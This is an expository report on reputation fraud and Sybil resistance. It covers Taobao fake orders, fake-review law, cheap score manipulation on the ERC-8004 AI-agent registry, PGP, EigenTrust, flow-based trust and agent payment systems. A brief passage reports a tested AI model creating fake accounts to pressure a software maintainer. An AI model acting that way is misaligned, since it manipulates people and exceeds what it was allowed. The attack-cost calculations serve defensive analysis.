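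The seller deposited the price of the goods and a commission with the website. A worker then searched for the product on Taobao, often browsed other shops, chatted with the seller, and paid through Taobao's escrow service. The seller bought a courier's tracking number for 40 to 70 cents, entered it, and usually shipped nothing. A few days later the worker confirmed delivery and left the highest rating. Taobao's escrow released the payment to the seller, and the website gave the worker the deposit and 80% of the commission.

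Taobao therefore had a real payment, a tracking number, a delivery confirmation and a plausible browsing history for an order in which no goods changed hands. The average commission was between 28 and 38 cents, so a fake order for physical goods cost the seller about a dollar at most.

Xu and colleagues identified the Taobao shops of 4,109 of these sellers and compared them with 4,000 randomly chosen shops of similar age and trade. Among clothing shops, the largest category, the median shop that bought orders gained 22 to 30 points in four weeks, depending on its age, while the median comparison shop gained none. In the top quarter of each group, the gap was roughly tenfold. Some of the difference probably reflects inactive comparison shops, since about half sold nothing all month. Taobao penalised only 89 of the 4,109 sellers, or 2.2%.

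One website also offered to take over a seller's shop and add 251 points for $96, or 10,001 points for $2,080. The researchers traced twelve sellers who used the service. Each seller's score jumped within a day and then stayed flat for ten to fifteen days, which suggests that the points alone brought in few real buyers. Taobao apparently caught two of the twelve and reset their scores to zero.

### What the law forbids

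In the United States, an FTC rule has prohibited fake reviews since 21 October 2024. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* explains that the rule also bans undisclosed reviews by insiders, the suppression of negative reviews, and rewards that depend on the opinion a review expresses. The last ban would cover the Amazon refunds, because the seller pays only for five-star reviews. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, and the FTC can go straight to federal court to seek it, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026).

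The FTC sent its first warning letters under the rule on 22 December 2025, to ten companies that it did not name publicly (KJK, *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) notes that the letters rest partly on consumer complaints and are not findings that anyone broke the rule. Ten is a small number compared with the activity that He and colleagues saw in 2020, when about 23 Facebook groups each carried an average of 568 requests for fake reviews a day, though some requests appeared in several groups.

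The United Kingdom's ban on writing or commissioning fake reviews took effect on 6 April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act also requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2025 Google and Amazon gave the authority formal undertakings to do more about fake reviews.

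To enforce these laws, regulators must identify someone to hold responsible. A blockchain shows which wallet rated an agent, but a regulator would still have to find out who controls that wallet. The US rule is about consumer reviews, so it may not cover ratings that companies' agents give each other.

### Four conditions for a usable score

A principal with AI agents can use them to create false supporters instead of recruiting people through a Facebook group. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model under test had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. Under ERC-8004, creating a fake rater requires only a wallet and a transaction fee.

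Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and feedback under the standard on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from its launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
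| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median fee for one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

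Xiong and colleagues argue that an average of these records is worth trusting only if it meets four conditions. All the records must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile raters must not be able to move the average wherever they like. Each record must reflect an interaction that others can verify. Manipulating the average must cost more than it can earn. They conclude that the registry meets none of the four.

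The scales differ because the standard lets developers decide what a number means. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were agents' revenue figures. ERC-8004's designers expect users to avoid mixing scales by selecting entries with the same tag, but even one tag can cover two scales. The 19 Ethereum entries tagged "review" have a median of 4, yet about a quarter of them are 86 or higher. Some reviewers apparently gave stars out of five and others gave points out of 100. An agent that got full marks from one reviewer of each kind would average 52.5.

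Nearly all the records also lack any declared payment or task. Real customers might not bother to attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues checked reviewers' payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the stablecoin USDC by the method that x402 payments use. The test was lenient because a payment to anyone counted, but it would miss a real buyer who paid from one wallet and left the rating from another.

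### What it costs to move a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to move the average to τ with a single extra rating, v*. The existing ratings add up to nm, so the new average is (nm + v*)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives

v* = (n + 1)τ − nm.

If an agent has 20 ratings with an average of 80, one rating of 290 raises the average to 90 (21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290). The contract would accept that rating, since it allows values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. Even the most-rated agent in the study, which had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, would fall to an average of zero after a single rating of about −155,000.

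This attack works only on a plain average of everything in the registry, which the designers of ERC-8004 themselves warn against. A service that ignores values outside 0 to 100 would throw out the 290. The attacker then has to submit several ratings at the maximum, vmax. With k of them, the average becomes (nm + k·vmax)/(n + k), and it reaches τ when

k = n(τ − m)/(vmax − τ),

rounded up to a whole number. The same agent now needs 20 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 20 maximal ratings. At the median fees in the table, those would cost about five cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. The last few points are the most expensive, since reaching 95 takes 60 ratings and reaching 99 takes 380, but even 380 ratings cost only about a dollar on Base.

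Lowering a high score takes fewer ratings than raising it. Two zeros bring an agent with 20 ratings from an average of 95 down to about 86, whereas raising an agent with 20 ratings from 85 to 90 takes ten ratings of 100. A competitor on Base could therefore push a good agent below 90 for about half a cent.

Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. Xiong and colleagues looked at tags that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100 and found that one maximal rating could raise the median agent's score on each blockchain to 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer such ratings. The median manipulation therefore takes one record, which costs from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum.

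To estimate the money at stake, they added up the x402 payments on Base that they could link to a single agent. Among agents with any such payments, the median had received 70 cents, 259 times the fee for one rating. This comparison is rough. It leaves out payments to shared wallets and through escrow, so many agents will have received more, and it counts everything the agent has earned, although an attacker would gain only the extra income from a better score. The sums were so small that few principals had much to gain from fraud yet.

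### Who wrote the feedback

Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's wallet first got the currency it needs to pay fees. They grouped reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first funder, including across blockchains, and flagged those groups as likely Sybils. This method flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base, 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BSC.

But many people get their first currency by withdrawing it from an exchange, and exchanges commonly send many customers' withdrawals from the same few wallets, so two strangers who use the same exchange can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but they describe no exclusion for the ordinary wallets of exchanges or platforms. Platforms could cause the same problem. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred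 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also sent its users a little currency for fees, the method would treat them all as one party. But excluding exchanges would let an attacker evade the method by funding each fake reviewer with a separate withdrawal.

Only 770 records on Base cite a payment, and 713 of them came from flagged reviewers, almost exactly the same share as among records without evidence. Of the 770, 668 cite a real payment into an escrow contract that one agent marketplace uses for all its jobs, although it isn't possible to tell from the escrow which agent each payment was for. At least 611 of these 668 records came from flagged reviewers, since only 57 of the 770 did not. The payments could be for fake orders like those on Taobao, or the method may have flagged the marketplace's ordinary customers.

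The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of those records gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. Strangers who used the same exchange would be unlikely to act this way. The funding rule alone would miss the 80 wallets because their direct funder was a contract. The researchers found them by tracing the contract's operator.

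Coordinated feedback can lower scores as well as raise them. For agents that also had feedback from unflagged reviewers, the researchers recalculated the score without the flagged records. On BSC, the flagged feedback had lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base it had made almost no difference (−0.2). An automated service that rates thousands of agents could produce a similar pattern without any intent to deceive. On Ethereum, flagged feedback had raised scores by a median of 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service. Buyers are most likely to choose those agents, so this looks more like deliberate promotion.

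The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds, an unknown number of whom are fake. Removing the flagged feedback left 77.9% of rated agents on BSC and 86.8% on Base with no usable feedback, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum.

Xiong and colleagues show that scores can be manipulated cheaply and that many probably have been. They don't show that anyone lost money as a result, or that a manipulated score has ever led a buyer to a worse agent. On Amazon, He and colleagues could connect fake reviews to sales because Amazon publishes product sales ranks.

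### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for ERC-8004 and similar registries. The first is a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. The second is a standard list of tags, each with a set unit, range and direction, including one tag for an overall rating on a fixed scale. The contract would reject values outside the range, such as the single rating of 290.

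They would also replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median protects well against a few extreme ratings, but it fails once most of the ratings come from the attacker. If the 20 honest ratings in the example were all 80, then 21 ratings of 100 from 21 different wallets would raise the median to 100, for about six cents in rating fees on Base.

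The fourth recommendation is to require each record to refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a settled payment, or at least to show separately how many records meet this condition. The requirement would exclude nearly all current feedback. But it wouldn't stop fake orders like those on Taobao, and agents make these cheaper. A principal can use a second wallet to buy a summary from its own agent and then rate the agent. The principal gets the money back, doesn't have to buy a tracking number, and pays only transaction fees and any marketplace fees.

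Xiong and colleagues also want influence over a score to cost more as the value at stake rises. Reviewers could put up a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their review, or ratings could count in proportion to the payments behind them. The second option is still vulnerable to fake transactions. If a marketplace charges 5%, a principal can create $1,000 of fake business for about $50.

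Their last proposal is to limit influence per principal instead of per wallet. Reviewers with the same source of funds would share one capped contribution, and wallets in an owner's funding group could not rate that owner's agents. But all the customers of an exchange might then have to share a single contribution. Exempting exchanges would avoid this but give attackers a way around the limit. The researchers also suggest grouping reviewers by attested identity instead. Someone would then have to check who each reviewer is, which brings back the certifying authority that Douceur thought necessary. PGP's designers had tried to do without one by letting each user decide whose word to trust.

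## PGP's web of trust and scores computed from a network

Phil Zimmermann released PGP in 1991 and set out its web of trust the following year. Anyone can create a PGP key and put any name on it, so a user who finds three keys labelled "Carol" needs a way to tell which one belongs to the Carol they know. There is no central authority, so the user follows signatures from people they know to people they don't. Some researchers now want a similar system for AI agents, with payments in place of signatures.

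### Believing a key and trusting its owner

When Alice meets Bob, she can look at his passport, compare his key's fingerprint (a code computed from the key) with the one on her screen, and sign the key. Her software then treats the key as valid.

Alice separately decides how much weight to give Bob's signatures on other people's keys, based on how carefully she thinks he checks before signing. This setting normally stays on her own computer, so nobody else learns how much she trusts him.

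GnuPG, a widely used free version of PGP, by default treats a key as valid if one fully trusted signer or three marginally trusted signers have signed it. The signers' own keys must also be valid, and the chain of signatures back to Alice's key can have at most five steps.

Suppose Bob has signed Carol's key and Carol has signed Dave's. If Alice fully trusts Bob's signatures, she gets a valid key for Carol. To get one for Dave, she must also decide how far to trust Carol's signatures. Requiring signatures from three marginally trusted signers protects Alice against one careless signer, but only if the three are different people. Someone who persuaded her to trust three of their false identities could make any key valid for her.

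### What happened to the web of trust

Few people ever joined the web of trust. Alexander Ulrich and colleagues analysed a copy of the public keyservers' data from December 2009 and found that only about 325,000 of roughly 2.7 million keys had a valid signature linking them to another key. About 45,000, or less than 2% of all keys, belonged to the largest group in which every key could reach every other through a chain of signatures. Even that figure overstates how many keys a user could verify, because a chain is usable only if it is short enough and the user trusts the signers along it.

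PGP was hard to use even without the web of trust. In a 1999 experiment by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, twelve people had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0, and most failed. Signing other people's keys takes even more work because the two people usually have to meet, and the signature mainly benefits strangers.

The best-known attacks came later and exploited the practice of looking up keys by their short IDs, the last eight characters of the fingerprint. There are only about 4.3 billion possible short IDs, and an ordinary graphics card could produce a key with any chosen one in about four seconds. In 2014, for a project called Evil32, Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson made copies of more than 20,000 keys from the well-connected core, with the same names and short IDs, and also copied the signatures between them. In 2016 the copies turned up on public keyservers, where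 anyone who searched by short ID could pick the wrong key.

The copies had signatures from each other but none from the real keys, so software that started from Alice's own key and followed signatures would never have reached them. People who skipped this check and trusted a name and an eight-character ID were at risk. GnuPG's developers later stopped showing these short IDs by default.

PGP's keyservers let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key, and they never deleted anything, so that no government could force them to remove a key. In June 2019 someone exploited this by attaching tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, who both worked on OpenPGP. The signatures didn't make any false key valid, but GnuPG became very slow or stopped working for users who downloaded the two keys.

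In July GnuPG's developers changed the default so that when the program fetches a key from a keyserver, it ignores signatures by anyone other than the key's owner. A new keyserver, keys.openpgp.org, had opened the month before. It confirms email addresses by sending a message to them, and it left out other people's signatures from the start. These changes protected users from junk, but most people no longer received the signatures that made up the web of trust. Some software projects have since replaced key signing with public logs.

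The two attacks exploited how people looked up keys and how servers stored them. Neither forged a chain of signatures from an honest user to a false key. The web of trust failed mainly because too few people did the work it required. AI agents could do much of that work, but a market of agents would also need software to decide whom to trust to vouch for others, a decision PGP left to people.

### EigenTrust and the need for someone to start from

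EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003, makes these decisions by formula. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off corrupt files as songs. Each peer i counts its good downloads from peer j, subtracts the bad ones, and calls the result sᵢⱼ. It then divides up one unit of trust among the peers that served it well:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

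Dividing by the total stops a peer from gaining influence by reporting a million good downloads. To get a score for the whole network, each peer's opinion counts in proportion to its own score:

tⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ.

Each score depends on other scores, so a computer can start with equal scores and repeat the calculation until they barely change. PageRank, the method behind Google's early search rankings, does much the same with links between web pages.

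Attackers can exploit this by trusting only each other, because trust that reaches them never leaves. EigenTrust therefore returns a share a of the trust, at every step, to peers that the designers trusted in advance:

tⱼ = (1 − a)Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + apⱼ,

where pⱼ is peer j's share of this starting trust and is zero for everyone else.

Suppose honest peers give 2% of their trust to a group of attackers who sometimes serve good files, and the attackers give all of theirs to each other. The attackers' final share of the score, m, then satisfies

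m = (1 − a)[m + 0.02(1 − m)].

If a is zero, the only solution is m = 1, so the attackers end up with everything. If a is 0.1, they end up with about 15%, and if it is 0.5, about 2%. The number of fake peers doesn't appear in the formula, so attackers gain nothing by creating more. But raising a also makes the scores depend more on the original list and less on what other peers have learned. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues don't regard EigenTrust as fully distributed, because someone has to choose that list (*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, 2021).

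### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a score can't resist Sybil attacks without such a starting point. Their result covers any score that depends only on the pattern of links and not on who is who.

An attacker can use fake identities to gain rank under any score that depends only on the pattern of links, unless the score ranks everybody equally and is therefore useless. Suppose a member called Dana outranks the attacker. The attacker creates a fake counterpart for every member, including Dana and itself, and links the fakes to each other in the same way as the originals. The network now consists of two identical halves, so the fake Dana must get the same score as the real one. The attacker therefore controls an identity that ranks as high as Dana, although no honest party has linked to any of the fakes.

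Evil32 was close to a real example, because a program that looked only at the pattern of signatures could hardly have told the copied core from the real one. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which the attacker needs only one extra identity and doesn't have to copy everything.

The proof doesn't apply to PGP because Alice's software starts from Alice's key. The copied network contains a fake Alice, but the real Alice has no links into the copy, so the two halves differ from her viewpoint. Any score computed from one asker's viewpoint can use this difference, but it may not use it well. Stannat and colleagues note that even a personalised PageRank can be manipulated by an attacker who creates one extra identity and joins it to their own with two heavy links, one in each direction. Another global score, hitting time, measures how soon a random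 walk along the links reaches a node. It resists manipulation better than PageRank does, but attackers can still gain significantly from fake identities, so Liu, Parkes and Seuken propose a personalised version in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*.

### Counting trust as flow

A max-flow score is the most trust that can flow from the asker to the rated party if each link is treated as a pipe with limited capacity. The flow can't exceed the total capacity of any cut, which is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the two.

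In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to an attacker's agent. The attacker creates four more identities and gives the links among its own agents a capacity of 1,000. All trust from honest agents still has to pass through the first two links, so no more than 20 can reach the attacker's agents. The attacker can freely create fake identities and links between them, but to get more than 20, it has to persuade an honest party to extend more trust.

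Sources disagree about how strong this protection is. Loiseau lists max-flow as safe against attackers who want a higher score but not against those who want a higher rank, while Stannat and colleagues describe it as safe against both. An example supports Loiseau. Suppose an asker's only links are to Victor, with a capacity of 5, and to Xavier, with a capacity of 3. Each of them has a link of the same capacity to Wendy, so Wendy scores 8 and Victor scores 5. Victor then makes his link to Wendy come from a second identity that nobody trusts. Wendy's score drops to 3, so Victor outranks her even though his own score is still 5.

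### Spending the same trust twice

A max-flow score has another weakness if an attacker uses many fake identities at once. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied networks whose members do unpaid work for each other, such as sharing files. Members report the work they have received, and nobody can check the reports. Each member uses the scores to decide whom to help next.

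Suppose Mallory does 10 units of work for Alice, invents a hundred people, and reports that each did 10 units of work for Mallory. A max-flow score gives each invented person 10 because it is calculated separately for each one, and every calculation can use Mallory's full link to Alice. Alice may then work for all hundred of them.

Seuken and Parkes proved that this problem is hard to avoid. Their theorem covers every scoring method that ignores members without links, treats strangers alike whatever their names, can raise a stranger's score after one report, and never rewards a false report over a true one. If a real stranger had worked for Mallory, her honest report would have raised his score with Alice. Alice cannot tell him from an invented stranger with the same report, so both must get the same score. Seuken and Parkes concluded that attackers could always get work without doing any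 in return.

Stannat and colleagues object that Mallory had to work for Alice before Alice would accept her word. If she does 10 units of work and her invented friend gets one unit in return, she has put in more than she got back. They report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with them. But her gain is again unlimited if adding a second invented friend doesn't lower the score of the first, a condition many existing methods meet. Mallory then still does only 10 units of work, however many friends she invents. She can also use a chain of invented friends who vouch for each other.

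Seuken and Parkes had already revised the theorem in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014) to count the attacker's initial work. They also found a way to limit the damage. Each time Alice works for someone on Mallory's recommendation, Alice's trust in Mallory falls, and once it runs out, Mallory's recommendations no longer help anyone. Mallory can still get a limited amount of free work. They proved that no method that passes on any trust and never rewards false reports can prevent this smaller abuse.

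This protection also harms honest people. If Mallory were honest and popular, her recommendations would still run out after a few uses, and strangers who came later would get less help than they deserved. Another defence in the 2011 paper recalculates each score with every possible group of up to K members removed and keeps the lowest result, so that K fake identities can't raise it. But a stranger then needs recommendations from more than K members, which few strangers have.

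Seuken and Parkes note that real money changes the problem of fake identities, because a fake identity needs money to buy anything. In a market of AI agents, fake buyers therefore can't get free work from sellers, but fake sellers could still use one good recommendation to take payments from many buyers.

Several systems limit this by treating trust as something that members can use up or that fades. SumUp, a voting system from 2009, uses flow to limit how many votes an attacker's identities can cast. Post, Shah and Mislove designed Bazaar for online marketplaces and based its links on past successful sales. Bazaar approves a purchase only if enough trust can flow from the buyer to the seller to cover the price. It sets that trust aside until the buyer reports back, and removes it if the buyer reports fraud. MeritRank, a newer design, tolerates fake identities but reduces what they gain.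 Trust shrinks with each step away from the member asking, as it ages, and when it depends on a single connection.

### Anduin: ranking sellers by who pays them

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to payments between AI agents. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC. They collected 66 million x402 payments from 23 March to 26 August 2026, made by about 163,000 buyers to about 50,000 providers on 16 blockchains. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

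Anduin does not use ratings. To score a provider that a buyer has never used, it looks for "co-users", other buyers who have paid at least one of the same providers as the buyer. If some co-users have also paid the new provider, the money they spent links the buyer to it.

Suppose a buyer has paid a translation agent $4. Co-user A has paid the translation agent $8 and a new summarising agent $8. Co-user B has paid each of them $1. Anduin has three rules for scoring the summarising agent:

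- Plain max-flow gives it 4. All trust has to start with the buyer's own $4, and the two co-users share it.
- The second rule lets each co-user draw on the full $4 separately. A can pass on 4, because the buyer's $4 is the smallest link on that route, and B can pass on 1. The score is 5.
- The third rule multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid both agents, which is two. This makes 8 available, and A can use all of it because A spent $8 with each agent. The score is 8.

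The second and third rules reward agreement between co-users, which plain max-flow ignores. Plain max-flow also produces many ties, because no provider can score more than the buyer has spent. In the tests, 78% of buyers had several candidates with the same score.

All three rules limit what an attacker can do with fake buyers. A fake buyer counts as a co-user only if it pays a provider that the real buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. An attacker who spends m dollars on these payments can't raise its own provider's score above m, however many identities it uses. A thousand fake buyers who each pay one cent can raise that score to at most 10.

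To test the rules, Ramji and colleagues ranked providers using the 90 days of payments before 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They compared this with the cost of putting an attacker's provider at the top of every buyer's list, which had 381 candidates on average.

| Rule | Buyer's next choice ranked first | Cost of first place for all test buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all |
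|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Separate flows added up | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Pooled flow (third rule) | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Counting co-users predicts about as well as the third rule but is 23 times cheaper to manipulate, because a fake co-user counts after paying only a tiny amount. The gap narrows to about 11 times for a place in the top 25. Ramji and colleagues also report an accuracy of 23.6% for a version of the third rule that uses the logarithm of the amounts paid, but they calculated the attack costs for the version in the table.

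The $8,259 is 20% of the test buyers' total spending. But the largest buyer had spent $12,612, almost a third of the total, and reaching first place on that buyer's list alone would cost $291. If that buyer kept spending at the same rate and sent a tenth of that spending to the attacker, the attacker would take in $1,261 over the next 90 days. Attacking one high-spending buyer could therefore be profitable even if attacking the whole market were not.

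### When Anduin's guarantees fail

The limit on an attacker's score assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. This is a strong assumption in a market where buyers try new services for a cent. Suppose the $4 in the example went to a hostile translation agent whose principal also owns the summarising agent. The principal creates 100 fake buyers, each of which pays $4 to each agent. The money stays with the principal, so the 200 payments cost only about $3.40 in fees, at Ramji and colleagues' average of 1.7 cents each. The second and third rules then both give the summarising agent a score of at least 400. Under plain max-flow, the score still can't exceed the $4 the buyer really spent, but that rule is the least accurate of the three.

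The proof also assumes that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's provider, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect real service. This leaves out exit fraud, in which a seller serves customers well for, say, two months and then cheats them. Such a seller gets a high score from honest payments and needs no fake buyers.

A payment also doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied. Under x402 the buyer usually pays before seeing the result, and 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in the data made only one payment. Some of those buyers may have received nothing useful and left. Repeat business is better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the third rule's accuracy rose to 25.5%. They didn't use this version in the main attack tests because they couldn't put a price on waiting.

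The accuracy figures have the same limitation, because they measure how well Anduin predicts buyers' next purchases, not whether those purchases turn out well. If buyers choose whatever a popular directory lists first, a score can predict their choices without distinguishing good providers from bad.

The tests also cover few buyers. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, 3,656 paid anyone in the following month, and only 813 of those paid a suitable provider for the first time. The researchers could check the next choice of only these 813, who made up 0.6% of buyers and about 1% of spending. The results may therefore not hold for buyers who appear once or always use the same service.

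A buyer with no payment history gets no scores from Anduin, and a new provider has no score until a co-user pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers could start with a list of approved providers. Whoever compiles that list would decide which providers new buyers see first, much as designers choose EigenTrust's starting peers.

### AgentValve: limiting what can be lost

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses flow to decide whether to allow a payment. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to certain other agents. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller.

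Suppose agent E wants to pay agent C $5. E has no link to C, but E trusts B and B trusts C. E finds this route with a separate program and submits it to AgentValve's smart contract. If both links have at least $5 available, the contract sends the money to C and reserves $5 on each link, so that no other payment can use the same trust in the meantime. E then reports on the result:

- After positive feedback, the contract frees the $5 on both links and adds a direct link of $5 from E to C.
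- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, it frees the $5 and adds nothing.
- After negative feedback, it permanently removes the $5 from both links.

Negative feedback stops C from using the same trust to take money from someone else, which addresses the problem that Seuken and Parkes found, but it doesn't return E's money. At any moment, the most that honest agents can lose to all of an attacker's identities combined is the total trust they have extended to those identities.

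New sellers need a first link, which they can buy for a nonrefundable fee from one of a few agents called TrustRoots, which Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. A $20 fee buys a $20 link, so a dishonest seller who pays the fee and then steals $20 only breaks even. Creating more identities doesn't help because each needs its own fee. Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees applies here too, but an honest seller can pay a small fee and earn larger links through good work.

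Attackers can also pose as buyers and give honest sellers negative feedback to destroy the trust between honest agents. Under AgentValve, an attacker's agent gets a link to an honest agent only by paying an honest seller and giving it positive feedback, and each false complaint uses up some of that link. If routes can be at most H links long, an attacker can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents for every dollar it pays them. If H is 4, an attacker who spends $100 can destroy up to $300 of trust. A competitor might still consider that worth the price.

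Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and on artificial workloads. With up to 10,000 fake identities, possible losses stayed within the limit. Because the limit follows from the design, this result mainly shows that the program works as intended. In the sabotage tests, specially constructed attacks did as much damage as the formula allows.

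At Ethereum's prices, it cost between 4 and 21 cents to approve a typical payment. This would be reasonable for a $50 job, but the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. Agents could use a cheaper blockchain or reserve AgentValve for larger purchases.

The limit on losses also depends on victims complaining in time. If a cheated buyer misses the deadline, the contract frees the reserved trust and the seller can use it again. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest buyers always meet the deadline. An agent that checks its purchases automatically could meet it, but only if it can tell that the work was bad.

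AgentValve also does not prevent exit fraud. A seller who completes $1,000 of well-rated sales to honest buyers can gain $1,000 of direct links, then take up to that much in a final round of thefts. This cap is still an improvement on a public score, which any number of buyers can rely on at once. But the links belong to an agent's identifier, so whoever takes over that identifier gets the trust without having completed any of the sales.

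## Bought, borrowed and transferred reputations

Selling an agent's identifier is one form of reputation laundering. In other forms, people have collected ratings through one-cent sales, attached old products' reviews to new products, and paid to share a stranger's credit history. The reviews and payments behind these records are often genuine, so a search for fake reviewers may find nothing wrong.

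### Feedback for a penny

In 2006 the economists Jennifer Brown and John Morgan described eBay listings that offered items at a fixed price of one cent. One of the items was an e-book on how to get free positive feedback. eBay charged 25 cents for the listing and 5 cents for the fixed-price option, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale. *You can buy a positive feedback on eBay for 29 cents* (2007) points out that the seller was really buying a positive rating.

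Unlike the fake paid orders on Taobao, these sales could be real. A buyer could pay for the e-book, receive it and be satisfied, which met eBay's requirement of a completed sale. The weakness was that the score counted a one-cent sale as much as a $1,000 one.

At 29 cents a rating, a score of 2,000 like John Swanson's would cost $580. In the postcard experiment, his record added about $1.20 to a typical sale, so a postcard dealer would need almost 500 sales to recover the cost. If the same 8.1% premium applied to $1,000 laptops, eight sales would be enough, or one if the seller took the buyer's money and never shipped the laptop.

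A customer can discount such a record only if they can see the price of each sale behind it. Seeing prices helps less with AI agents, because the median x402 payment is one cent and even an honest agent normally has a long list of tiny sales. That list is still poor evidence of how the agent would handle a $1,000 job.

### Accounts for sale or rent

Someone who buys an existing account doesn't have to collect ratings. According to US prosecutors, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website called UpworkSell that sold and rented out accounts on American freelance platforms. His customers were programmers abroad, including North Koreans, and he managed about 871 identities. US authorities seized the website in 2024, and he pleaded guilty in 2025.

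A client who hires through such an account sees a name and perhaps a work history that belong to someone other than the programmer. The platform can see more, such as a login from a new country. Didenko also helped customers hide their location by arranging for people in the United States to host laptops that the programmers controlled from abroad. The size of this trade is hard to estimate because a client who gets acceptable work has no reason to complain.

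### A new product with old reviews

Amazon lets sellers list versions of a product, such as different bottle sizes, on one page with shared ratings. The Bountiful Company, which makes vitamins and supplements, used this feature to combine new supplements with different, established products. Customers then saw the new supplements with the established products' reviews, average ratings and "#1 Best Seller" or "Amazon's Choice" badges.

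In February 2023 the FTC brought its first case against this practice, known as review hijacking. Bountiful settled before any court ruled on the dispute, agreeing to pay $600,000 and stop creating misleading combinations. The company said in NutraIngredients' *FTC charges The Bountiful Company for ‘review highjacking’ on Amazon* (2023) that it settled to avoid a long and costly legal fight. It maintained that the combinations helped people find similar products and that nobody was deceived or harmed.

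A combined average can hide even a bad product. Suppose an established supplement has 5,000 ratings with an average of 4.6 stars, and a new one has 10 ratings with an average of 2.5. The combined average is

(5,000 × 4.6 + 10 × 2.5)/5,010 ≈ 4.6.

Customers need to know which product each review describes. The FTC proposed a specific ban on review hijacking but left it out of its 2024 rule on fake reviews, so it still has to rely on the general law against deceptive practices.

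The owner of an ERC-8004 agent can do something similar without asking a marketplace. The owner can turn a translation agent into a trading agent by editing its registration file, and the translation ratings will stay attached to the agent's number. If the owner links to a new file, the public log shows the change. But if the file is on an ordinary web server, the owner can rewrite it at the same address and leave no trace on the blockchain. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* recommends storage systems that calculate a file's address from its contents, so that any edit produces a new address.

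### Renting a credit history

Borrowers can also add someone else's good history to their own credit file. A credit card holder can name an "authorized user", who may use the card but doesn't have to repay the debt. The account's history then appears in the user's file, including the years before the user joined.

Counting authorized-user accounts in a person's credit history began as a protection for married women, because lenders often reported joint accounts only under the husband's name. Since 1975, US rules have required lenders to consider the history of a spouse's account if the applicant is an authorized user on it. Lenders generally report all authorized users without noting which are spouses, so scoring firms can't tell whether an authorized user is a spouse or a stranger.

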